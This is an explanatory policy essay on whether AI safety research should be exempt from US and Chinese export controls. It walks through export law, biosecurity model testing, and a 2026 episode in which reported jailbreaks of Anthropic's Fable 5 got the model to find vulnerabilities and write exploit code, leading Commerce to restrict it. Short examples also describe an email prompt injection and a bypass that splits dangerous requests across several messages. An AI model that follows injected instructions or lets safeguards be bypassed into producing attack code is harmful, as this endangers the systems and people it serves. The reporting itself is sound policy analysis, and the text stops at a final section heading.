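# Should AI safety research be exempt from national security restrictions?

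## What counts as safety research, and what an exemption would exempt it from

The dispute over exempting AI safety research from national security restrictions is mainly about whether a rival state should get a laboratory's findings on how to make advanced AI safer. In practice the two states are the United States and China, which build the most advanced systems and which both restrict, or have drafted rules to restrict, exports of AI technology. One reason to share a finding is that an accident with a powerful system in one country could hurt people in the other. The reasons to withhold it are that it might also make the rival's systems more capable in other ways, or show the rival how to attack the home country's systems.

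People often argue about this without defining "safety research" or "exempt". Each term can mean several things, and someone can reasonably support an exemption under some of those meanings but not others.

### The main kinds of safety research

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried about machines far more capable than people. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda, then turned that worry into engineering questions, such as how to stop a system from gaming the reward it learns from, or how people can oversee work too large for them to check.

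*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is the broadest recent overview of the field, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. It covers only technical research "focused on making AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". This defines safety research by what the researchers are trying to achieve, and the word "merely" leaves room for methods that also make AI more powerful.

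Five kinds of research matter most in the dispute:

- Alignment training changes a model so that it behaves as its developers intend. People rate the answers of a shop's chatbot, for example, and training on those ratings teaches it to admit that it does not know the refund policy instead of inventing one.
- Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, to explain or predict its behaviour. A bank might want to know which details in a loan application led its model to turn a customer down, and researchers would look for the answer in the model's internal workings.
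- Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do, dangerous things included. Before a chatbot goes on sale, testers might ask it for help breaking into a home router and record how far it gets.
- Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to behave properly when someone is trying to trick it. An email assistant should ignore a line hidden in an incoming message that orders it to forward the whole inbox.
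- Verification gives one party a way to check another's claims about its AI systems or its computing. A picture editor who finds the invisible watermark of an image generator knows that the photograph is artificial, whatever the sender claims.

The boundaries of safety research are unclear. Research on control, which means monitoring a system in use and stepping in when it misbehaves, is closely related to alignment research, and robustness research overlaps with ordinary computer security. "Verification" is even harder to define. Engineers use the word for checking that a system meets its specification, but *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses it more broadly, to include checking how much computing a country has used to train a model. A rule that exempted "verification research" without defining it would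 leave lawyers unsure what it covered.

The mix of safety research has also changed. By the count in *Whose Safety?* (2026), interpretability and related work on understanding models fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. Work on attacking or constraining models, which includes robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling, rose from 18% to 60%. The 2020 shares probably rest on very few papers (55.9% is 19 out of 34), so the exact size of the shift is uncertain, but its direction is unlikely to be due to chance.

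According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nearly all leading models go through adversarial training, in which developers attack a model and train it to withstand the attack, though attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate. Interpretability is little used in production. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, treats it as an open question whether interpretability helps to detect deception or find dangerous abilities any better than other methods. These findings complicate both sides of the dispute, because adversarial training, the safety work developers rely on most, is also the closest to attack techniques, and the value of interpretability for safety is still unproven even though it looks most like pure science.

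### Four meanings of "exempt"

The weakest form of exemption would let researchers publish papers and code without a government permit. Rivals would have access too, since researchers can't publish only to allies or take a publication back. Some people would restrict publication of AI research in general. The treaty proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) names publication and funding as places where a state could begin restricting research, though it targets research that advances capabilities.

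"Exempt" can also mean that foreign colleagues are allowed to see unpublished work. Under the American rule on "deemed exports", showing controlled know-how to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Writers in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describe how this affects biosecurity. American companies test their models to make sure they will not help anyone build a biological weapon. Many of the best experts for these tests are foreign nationals, so a company that runs the tests in good faith in the United States may break export law. An exemption in this sense mostly concerns a company's own staff and advisers and need not involve a rival state.

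A third policy is to give findings to a rival on purpose. The standard precedent is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States shared basic designs for it with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, because Americans were also safer if no Soviet officer could launch a weapon on his own.

The most demanding policy is joint research. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, where parties agree on goals and pursue them separately, from collaboration, where they do the work together. Their example of coordination is the ministerial statement that 27 countries and the EU signed at Seoul in 2024, and their example of collaboration is the joint testing of a model by the American and British AI safety institutes. Collaborators may need access to each other's computers and models as well as their results, which is why Bucknall and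 colleagues include sabotage among the four risks they weigh.

Publication and access for colleagues only require the government to step back and let researchers decide what to share. Deliberately giving research to others and conducting joint research also require someone to act. Even if a legislature exempted safety research from every licensing requirement, a company could still keep its best method to itself.

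Someone can favour one of these policies and oppose another, as most people who write about the subject do. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026), who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, would let even adversaries have a technique that made a model "25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable". He would also exchange approaches to testing for dangerous abilities. Yet he wants American negotiators to walk away if China offers more safety in return for looser controls on chips. He also co-wrote *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), whose title might suggest a more sweeping view.

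MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, draw a similar line. They favour an exchange of technical best practices between the two governments but would keep export controls, open-source policy and access to American models off the agenda. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) takes almost the opposite view. It suggests that the United States should probably avoid technical matters and that risk management and incident reporting are safer subjects. Both papers favour talking to China, but they disagree about whether the talks should include sharing technical methods.

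The American government has taken different but compatible positions on sharing AI models with foreigners and on sharing ways of testing them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department asked the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, a restriction the department later lifted, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. By November the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" with China, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

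### The restrictions

Five kinds of restriction can limit AI safety research. The first is export licensing, which requires government permission to send a controlled item abroad. American export rules cover information as well as goods (Cremean, 2026). Rules on foreign staff keep people of certain nationalities away from controlled work. A complete ban on foreign staff would shut most engineers at some American laboratories out of their own models, since up to 70% of technical staff at some laboratories are foreign-born, according to another Lawfare article. Limits on collaboration and funding govern whom researchers may work with and whose money they may take. One proposal described in the American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* would let the Commerce Department require security checks before an American laboratory works with one linked to the Chinese military. Classification makes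 information a state secret, and it can apply to safety work when tests of a model's knowledge of nuclear or biological weapons use secret information. The fifth kind is companies' own secrecy, which no change in export law would remove.

Export licensing is the restriction people usually have in mind, and in 2026 it was applied directly to AI models. The June request to Anthropic was a letter that, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), required a licence before the two models went to any foreign person anywhere.

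China's commerce and science ministries also proposed, on 16 October 2026, adding 40 technologies to the country's list of controlled exports, 23 of them in AI. The proposal is still a draft, but exporters must already register transfers of anything on it. According to Alex Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the draft would ban the export of especially accurate systems for detecting deepfakes in data that crosses the border, and would require licences for other highly capable tools that detect AI-generated content. Bucknall and colleagues count the detection of AI-generated content as verification research, so the draft would directly restrict one kind of safety research.

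Under the draft, a large model would need an export licence if it ranked in the world's top ten on any of several measures, including "safety performance," according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Read literally, the draft could restrict a Chinese model for being unusually safe, though it is unclear whether the ministries intend that. The draft does not cover technology that is already public through downloadable models or the scientific literature, so it resembles the American rule in how it treats published work.

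### Where the sides part

People who favour sharing argue that safety findings protect everyone and give away little competitive advantage, so governments should allow them to be shared across borders. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* makes the usual comparison with Boeing and Airbus, which compete but still exchange information on aviation safety. However, it excludes sensitive intellectual property and refers only to "certain" safety research, which falls well short of a blanket exemption.

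Those who favour restriction argue that methods for making AI safer too often also make it more capable or more useful to an army, so a government that shares them is arming its rival. A middle position is that governments should decide area by area, because the answer depends on the research. Bucknall and colleagues take this view and judge verification and shared protocols easier to cooperate on than evaluations or shared infrastructure. Their protocols are written procedures, such as common standards for reporting incidents, and overlap heavily with the subjects that RAND considers safe to discuss. The cautious therefore agree on a good deal with those who would decide area by area, but they disagree about the technical work.

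They disagree partly about facts. One disputed question is how large the capability spillover is, meaning how much a piece of safety research improves general performance as a side effect. Sheehan's 25 and 2 percent are invented figures for an easy case. Cases are hard when the two numbers are close together or nobody can estimate them. Another disputed question is how much publishing a weakness or a defence teaches a rival about defeating the publisher's own systems.

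A rival government with more reliable AI may have fewer accidents, or it may trust the technology with more dangerous jobs. RAND makes the comparison to seatbelts and brakes, which can help a driver go "faster and more dangerously". Chinese researchers would probably discover most of the same methods eventually, so withholding a finding would only delay them, and the sides disagree about how much a delay of some months matters.

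Even people who agree on everything else have trouble with how an official should decide whether a piece of work is safety research. If the test is the work's aim, as in the Singapore definition, almost any laboratory can describe its work so that it passes. If the test is the work's effect, the official has to judge how much it will improve a rival's systems before anyone has tried it on them.

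## How US export control law treats safety research

US export law has no category for safety research, so officials do not have to decide whether a piece of work qualifies. How the law treats information about making a chatbot safer depends, as with other technical information, on what the information is for, whether it is public, and who receives it.

Two sets of regulations matter for safety research. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items and the information needed to make or use them. The ITAR are stricter but apply to only a small part of safety research, mainly tests of what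 weapons information a model can provide.

### How the law decides

The EAR apply to information only if it is "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a product. A protocol for growing a dangerous virus meets that definition, but a study showing that chatbots flatter their users probably doesn't.

According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, technology that falls under the EAR needs an export licence only where another part of the regulations requires one. Commerce keeps a list of controlled items, and everything else under the EAR is classed as EAR99. Whether an item needs a licence depends on what it is, the country, the recipient and the intended use. Most safety findings probably never need a licence, because they concern AI models. Before June 2026 Commerce had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, according to the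 law firm Mayer Brown in an article on Mondaq.

The ITAR's equivalent term is "technical data". eCFR's *Technical data*, the government's online text of the rule, defines this to include information "required for the design, development, production" or operation of military items. The definition excludes principles "commonly taught in schools, colleges, and universities".

The next step is to check whether the information is public. Section 734.7 of the EAR excludes unclassified information that someone has "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on an open website is enough. Under eCFR's *Published*, the exclusion also covers a manuscript sent to "domestic or foreign co-authors, editors, or reviewers", if the author intends to make it public once a journal accepts it. A researcher in Boston who plans to publish a paper on detecting deceptive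 models can therefore send the draft to a co-author in Beijing without an export licence from Commerce. The exclusion does not cover some encryption software or files that let a machine make a gun. The encryption exception could affect verification research, some of which relies on cryptography.

The ITAR are narrower here too. Their "public domain" exclusion covers information released through a list of channels, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, including bookshops, public libraries, patents, open conferences in the United States, and fundamental research at American universities. Public release by other means, such as a company posting a report online, needs approval from the relevant government agency.

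Section 734.8 of the EAR excludes unpublished technology from the regulations if it "arises during, or results from, fundamental research and is intended to be published". Fundamental research means work whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the research community" and whose researchers have not accepted secrecy for commercial or national security reasons. A sponsor may check a draft to make sure it does not reveal the sponsor's own confidential information. But the exclusion stops applying to a result once a company decides to keep it to itself.

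If a safety method counts as controlled technology, a company may need a licence to explain it privately to one Chinese employee, even though the company can publish the same method where every laboratory in China can read it.

The last step is to identify who receives the information. BIS's *Export* (section 734.13) defines exports to include both sending an item abroad and "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology or source code "to a foreign person in the United States". The second kind is called a deemed export, and it is treated as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. BIS's *Release* covers spoken exchanges, so a conversation at a whiteboard can be an export.

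The deemed export rule does not apply to US permanent residents or certain protected groups, according to the University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule*. The high share of foreign-born staff at American laboratories overstates how many people the rule affects because it includes naturalised citizens and green-card holders.

### Why fundamental research is free

The exclusion for fundamental research dates from the Cold War. In the early 1980s American officials worried that the Soviet Union and its allies were using American science to improve their armies. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The study concluded in 1982 that much American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed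 little to the loss.

On 21 September 1985, President Reagan's administration issued National Security Decision Directive 189. The directive, published as the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), required the results of fundamental research to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control over federally funded research, the government was to classify it. Agencies had to consider classification before awarding a grant, so that scientists would know from the start whether they could publish.

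The directive forbids other restrictions on unclassified research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", which leaves a gap because Congress can write export controls into a statute. At the time, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reported relief among academics but warned that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole.

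The directive also covers only federally funded work at colleges, universities and laboratories, but companies do much of today's AI safety research with their own money. The EAR's exclusion is broader and can cover a company's research if the company lets its researchers publish. The ITAR's provision for fundamental research applies only to accredited American universities.

### A public paper and a private report

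Suppose the safety team at a San Francisco company discovers that its model refuses dangerous biology questions but answers them when a user splits the request across several innocent-looking messages. The team also finds a training method that fixes the problem.

If an AI company publishes a paper on a safety research method, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do not restrict the paper, and anyone in any country may read it. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) matter only if the paper reproduces model answers that contain military technical data. In that case, the company cannot rely on the ITAR exclusion for university research, and posting the paper without government approval might break the law.

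If the company instead keeps the method secret and gives a written report to a foreign colleague in the same office, neither the publication exclusion nor the fundamental-research exclusion applies. Sharing a report that describes only a training method probably still requires no licence, because such a method is unlikely to be on Commerce's control list. If the report includes the model's dangerous answers as evidence, the company has to check what those answers contain and the colleague's nationality. The company could avoid much of the problem by leaving the answers out, but a colleague trying to fix the weakness may need to see them.

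### Transcripts of biological-weapons tests

A full transcript of the test is the most likely of these documents to need a licence. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes how testers ask a model short questions about biological weapons, hold long conversations with it about weapon ideas, and ask it to engineer harmless organisms as a stand-in for dangerous ones. If the model does well, the transcript may contain information that the regulations restrict.

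The exclusion for published information does not cover confidential test results. Training the model only on public data does not solve the problem either, because a model can combine public facts into guidance that nobody has published.

The EAR restricts information such as proprietary know-how for producing Nipah virus, the 1918 influenza strain or the poison ricin. Companies need no licence to share certain biological technology with nationals of the 43 countries in the Australia Group, which cooperate against chemical and biological weapons. Sharing it with a specialist from another country, such as China, usually requires a licence. A first licence can take a month or more, while companies under competitive pressure try to finish their tests within weeks.

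Part of the delay occurs only at the start, because BIS can grant a company a licence that lets it share repeatedly with named people for several years. A company would also need no licence under the EAR to share with many of the Canadian, British and European experts whom Bloomfield and colleagues use as examples.

The ITAR are the bigger obstacle. They cover biological agents designed or modified for military use, and even an informal discussion with a foreign colleague about how a model might help to weaponise anthrax could count as an export. Their exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia exclude information about biological agents. A company must therefore restrict that part of the work to "US persons" or ask the State Department for authorisation, which can also take a month or more to get and last for several years.

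Another part of the EAR bars Americans, anywhere in the world, from providing a service that they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues worry that an American who tests a model by getting it to describe such a weapon could fear prosecution. They think the rule should not apply to good-faith testing, which is surely the sensible reading, since the tester is trying to prevent the weapon. But BIS had not said so when they wrote, and a cautious researcher might avoid the most useful tests.

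Bloomfield and colleagues do not name a test that a company cancelled or cut short because of these rules. Their main evidence from a company is a letter that OpenAI sent on 27 October 2025 to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had asked for examples of federal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI (OSTP, 2025).

Christopher Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, raises export rules in a single bullet point of an 11-page letter that is mostly about electricity, factories and training workers. He asks BIS and the State Department's directorate to give general permission for exports and deemed exports connected with safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and in "other sensitive domains". Alternatively, he asks them to confirm that no permission is necessary, which suggests that OpenAI was not sure what the law required.

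Lehane complains of "a lengthy license approval process" but does not say how long OpenAI had waited, or whether it had ever applied. The letter is good evidence that a major developer was worried about the rules, but weak evidence of how much testing they had prevented. Lehane also asks for much less than a general exemption for safety research. OpenAI wanted its "vetted personnel" to be able to work together, and did not ask to share its findings with a rival state.

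### How the same rules encourage testing

Export controls also give companies a reason to test what their models can reveal before releasing them. If a public chatbot gave a foreign user controlled information about a pathogen, the developer might be responsible for an illegal export. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want the agencies to make testing easier without removing the legal risk of releasing a dangerous model.

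Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains why the developer would probably be liable. The foreign user receives the information and so can't be the exporter. The developer decides who may use the model and what safeguards it has. Civil penalties do not depend on intent, so the developer would not automatically escape them by showing that a user had jailbroken the model.

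The article also reports a test by the Law Reform Institute, working with an expert who used to analyse ITAR questions for the State Department. The institute asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about military items, and every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one category. The institute did not build a way to check whether the answers were correct, and it calls the results a proof of concept. Khawam and Schnabel both work at the institute, so the test does not independently support their argument.

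These findings suggest that the legal risk is real, but they don't show that it changes what companies do. According to Just Security, the agencies had given no authoritative guidance on how the rules apply to a model's answers, so a company might reasonably doubt that the agencies would enforce them. Testing may also leave a record that the company knew about a problem, which could make some companies less willing to look for one.

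### Access to an unreleased model

Suppose the San Francisco company wants a researcher in London to check that its fix works before it releases the model. She will probably send the model messages over the internet and read its answers, while the software stays on the company's computers.

It is unclear whether this needs a licence. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and BIS still has them on its website, according to Mondaq. On that view the researcher can use the model without a licence. But the opinions predate chatbots that could write a technical manual on request, and an answer that contains controlled information could be an export even if using the model is not. A researcher who tests the model's knowledge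 of pathogens may therefore need a licence, while one who tests whether it is polite is unlikely to need one.

A company's own foreign staff face the same difficulty when they use internal models, which may be more capable than the public versions and have fewer safeguards. Just Security recommends "Technology Control Plans", which universities and defence companies already use. Under these plans, the company logs what staff ask its models, screens people before giving them access, and audits its own compliance. This would reduce the risk of a violation without excluding foreign staff altogether, but the company would still have to work out which answers the law restricts.

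Some safety research needs more than remote use of a model. Interpretability researchers usually need the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended export controls to model weights. The Trump administration then adopted a policy of not enforcing it. That policy protects companies less than repeal would, because officials could later decide to enforce the rule.

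The fundamental-research exclusion does not exempt researchers from a control on weights, even if they plan to publish. The exclusion, in section 734.8, covers what the research produces but, under a note to the rule, not controlled technology released to researchers for the work. The control does not apply to weights that anyone may download, because they are already public.

The AI Diffusion Rule controlled model weights but left open whether a model as a whole counts as technology. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but a Mondaq article traces that wording to at least 1996, long before today's chatbots. Commerce's June 2026 letter to Anthropic went further than the rule, and Mayer Brown's lawyers argue that the letter treated remote access as an export, contrary to the advisory opinions.

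The lawyers cite the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS the power to regulate remote access to items under the EAR. They reason that Congress would not need to grant this power if BIS already had it. The argument is reasonable but not decisive, since legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that is in doubt. Michael Lawler, the Republican congressman who introduced the bill, seems to share the lawyers' reading. He told Congress that the current "physical export controls" do not apply to remote access, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

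The bill mainly targets Chinese companies that rent advanced American chips in data centres outside China. By 17 November 2026 the House had passed it but the Senate had not, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. If it becomes law, it could also affect safety testing, because Commerce could put certain AI models on its control list and require a licence before foreign testers used them over the internet. Nobody could cite the old advisory opinions against that requirement.

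On 16 November 2026, before the Senate had acted on chips, the Commerce Department issued a rule that took effect immediately. It requires overseas data centres serving companies in China, Russia and some other countries to identify their end users, and it adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Korea Times describes it as a rule about chips and servers, and Kurland (2026), in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*, likewise presents it as a restriction on China's access to computing power.

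Commerce appears to have issued no general rule or guidance on AI models since July 2026. The researcher in London would still be relying on advisory opinions that BIS has not withdrawn but that Commerce did not follow in June.

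## The June 2026 order that began with a jailbreak report

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of American companies access to Mythos, a model that can find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. The companies were supposed to use it to repair their own systems, under a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June Anthropic released two newer models built on the same underlying system. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Fable 5 was available to anyone and had safeguards meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks.

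Three days later the Commerce Department restricted both models. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review call this the first known use of American export controls on a particular advanced AI model. The immediate cause seems to have been a report by Amazon researchers on a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

### From the report to the shutdown

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs the events mostly from unnamed people close to the companies. By its account, Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told Anthropic about the jailbreak first. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios,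 2026).

Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. it had cut off its users.

Commerce did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg News obtained a copy. According to its report in Business Standard, Lutnick required a licence "prior to the export, reexport, or transfer (in-country)" of either model to any destination or any "foreign person". He threatened criminal and civil penalties, set no end date and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Because he included deemed exports, the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

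The order allowed Americans to keep using the models. Anthropic shut them down for everyone because, it said, it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

### How access came back

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington within days, but the talks had stalled by 16 June. Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. According to the Mayer Brown lawyers on Mondaq, it exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It did not mention exemptions for Fable 5. For a few days, foreign engineers at Anthropic could apparently use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5, which Anthropic had considered safe enough for the public.

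Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to GovCon Wire's *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Mythos 5 came back more slowly. Its first approved users were all American, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners.

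Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and that it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. With the new classifier, harmless coding and debugging requests are also rejected more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most powerful models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing for joint research. It also promised to work towards an industry-wide security standard and proposed a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic presents these as its own commitments, some of which extend earlier work, so it is unclear whether Commerce demanded any of them.

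### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public statement of the government's case. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. By his account, the export control was a reluctant last resort. An unnamed official was harsher in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), saying that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released Fable 5 anyway. Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved the release.

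Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued the same evening as the order, called the jailbreak narrow. The company said the technique was little more than asking the model to fix the flaws in a particular codebase, and that the flaws it found were minor and already known. Anthropic acknowledged having received only "verbal evidence" from the government.

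On 30 June, after reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, Anthropic said that Fable 5 had identified a number of vulnerabilities and had written code showing how to exploit one of them. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit. If those tests are right, the technique gave Chinese users nothing they could not already get from a Chinese model.

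The tests are Anthropic's own, and it had an obvious interest in the result. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with Amazon's report, in which the researchers asked the questions that ordinary defenders ask. But Anthropic had given her the report. The company also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which would be better evidence if CAISI had said so itself.

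Another finding gives more support to the government's concern. On 9 June Xander Davies, who leads the red team at Britain's AI Security Institute, wrote on X that he and a colleague had jailbroken Fable 5 within a few hours. After two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack. The Stack quotes him as reporting "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak", one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. No public evidence links his post to the order, but his findings suggest that Fable 5's safeguards were open to broader attacks than the one in Amazon's report.

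The two sides may also have disagreed about what the government should measure. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes controls on models that add to what an adversary can already do from broader controls on any model with a dangerous capability. Anthropic's defence depends on the narrower approach. The argument for the broader one is that a government can't take a capability back after it has spread. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not raise the same concern because they fell short of Mythos. If the government was worried about everything behind Fable 5's safeguards, matching one exploit with GPT-5.5 does not resolve that concern. The answer depends on how much further an attacker could have taken the jailbreak, which the public evidence does not show.

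Several other claims about the government's motives are second-hand:

- Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one unnamed person who said that officials suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. Anthropic says the White House never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.
- Fortune (2026) repeats a Politico report, also from an unnamed source, that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.
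- Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency wanted emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had by then added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for access to Mythos.

If the Post is right, the jailbreak report gave officials an occasion for a restriction that some of them already wanted.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, as S&P Global (2026) reported in July. He also confirmed that there was no interagency review. His answers do not settle whether Amazon's report prompted the evaluation.

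### The legal grounds and the lawsuit

Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce temporarily restrict a technology if it is "emerging" or "foundational" and national security depends on it. Under section 744.22(b) of the EAR, BIS can tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of its product reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. BIS does this through an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

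Lawyers mostly found this use of the tool novel, partly because it broke with Commerce's past treatment of models and remote access. Lutnick also did not identify any controlled item that the models were needed to make or use, although the legal definition of technology depends on such a link. And he used a rule about military intelligence in certain countries to restrict all foreigners, including Canadians and Britons.

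Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how Commerce might defend its view of remote access. A rival can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation, so access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology. The essay finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule leaves out the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can work backwards from it to the source code.

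Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the order and thinks it had a "facially plausible" basis. A model's weights are technology, and answers that help someone carry out a cyberattack might be too. However, users never receive the weights, so a control on them would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees. A control on dangerous answers could justify a complete ban only if the safeguards were inadequate, so the legal question depends on the disputed jailbreak. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

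Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. The company relied on Fable 5, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion argued that the order exceeded Commerce's powers under the Export Control Reform Act and asked the court to set the order aside. Anthropic did not join the suit.

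Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* that Legion dropped its claims after Commerce lifted the controls. The case therefore produced no ruling on whether access to a model is an export, and Commerce can still send another such letter. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't bring new models to the government voluntarily.

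### The effect on safety researchers

Lutnick's order restricted two models but no research findings. It did not stop Amazon from publishing its report or require Davies to take down his posts about jailbreaking the same model. A legal exemption for published safety research would therefore have made no difference.

The order cut some safety researchers off from the models they were studying. Britain's AI Security Institute was evaluating Mythos 5 and Fable 5 when it lost access, according to The Next Web. Anthropic's foreign employees needed a licence for two weeks to use Mythos 5, and for a little longer to use Fable 5, while the company was repairing the weakness that had worried the government. Rozenshtein had warned on 15 June that a control on the weights could shut out "some of the very researchers needed to fix the problems".

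It is hard to tell how much this slowed the repair. Anthropic had the new classifier ready within the same two and a half weeks, and in its two statements it did not mention a delay or say how many safety staff the order affected.

An exemption for unpublished work with foreign colleagues might have helped these researchers, but only if it covered the models as well as the findings. The second letter came close to such an exemption for Anthropic's staff, though Lutnick defined the exempt group by employer, so it covered sales staff as well as safety researchers. Britain's institute would still have needed its own permission. Governments would probably find that harder to grant, since an outside tester needs access to the dangerous abilities that the control is meant to contain.

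The episode could also make companies more reluctant to report jailbreaks. Amazon reported a weakness in a partner's product, and within two days the partner had to withdraw it. So far there is little sign of such reluctance. Anthropic has invited outside researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5, and Amazon is helping it draft the proposed severity scale.

Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out allied safety institutes weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis. Britain's institute may since have lost some access again. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had let American organisations, but not the British institute, test Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The Next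 Web had not verified the report, and Anthropic had not publicly explained the decision, so any connection with the June order is a guess.

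## The case for sharing safety research with rival states

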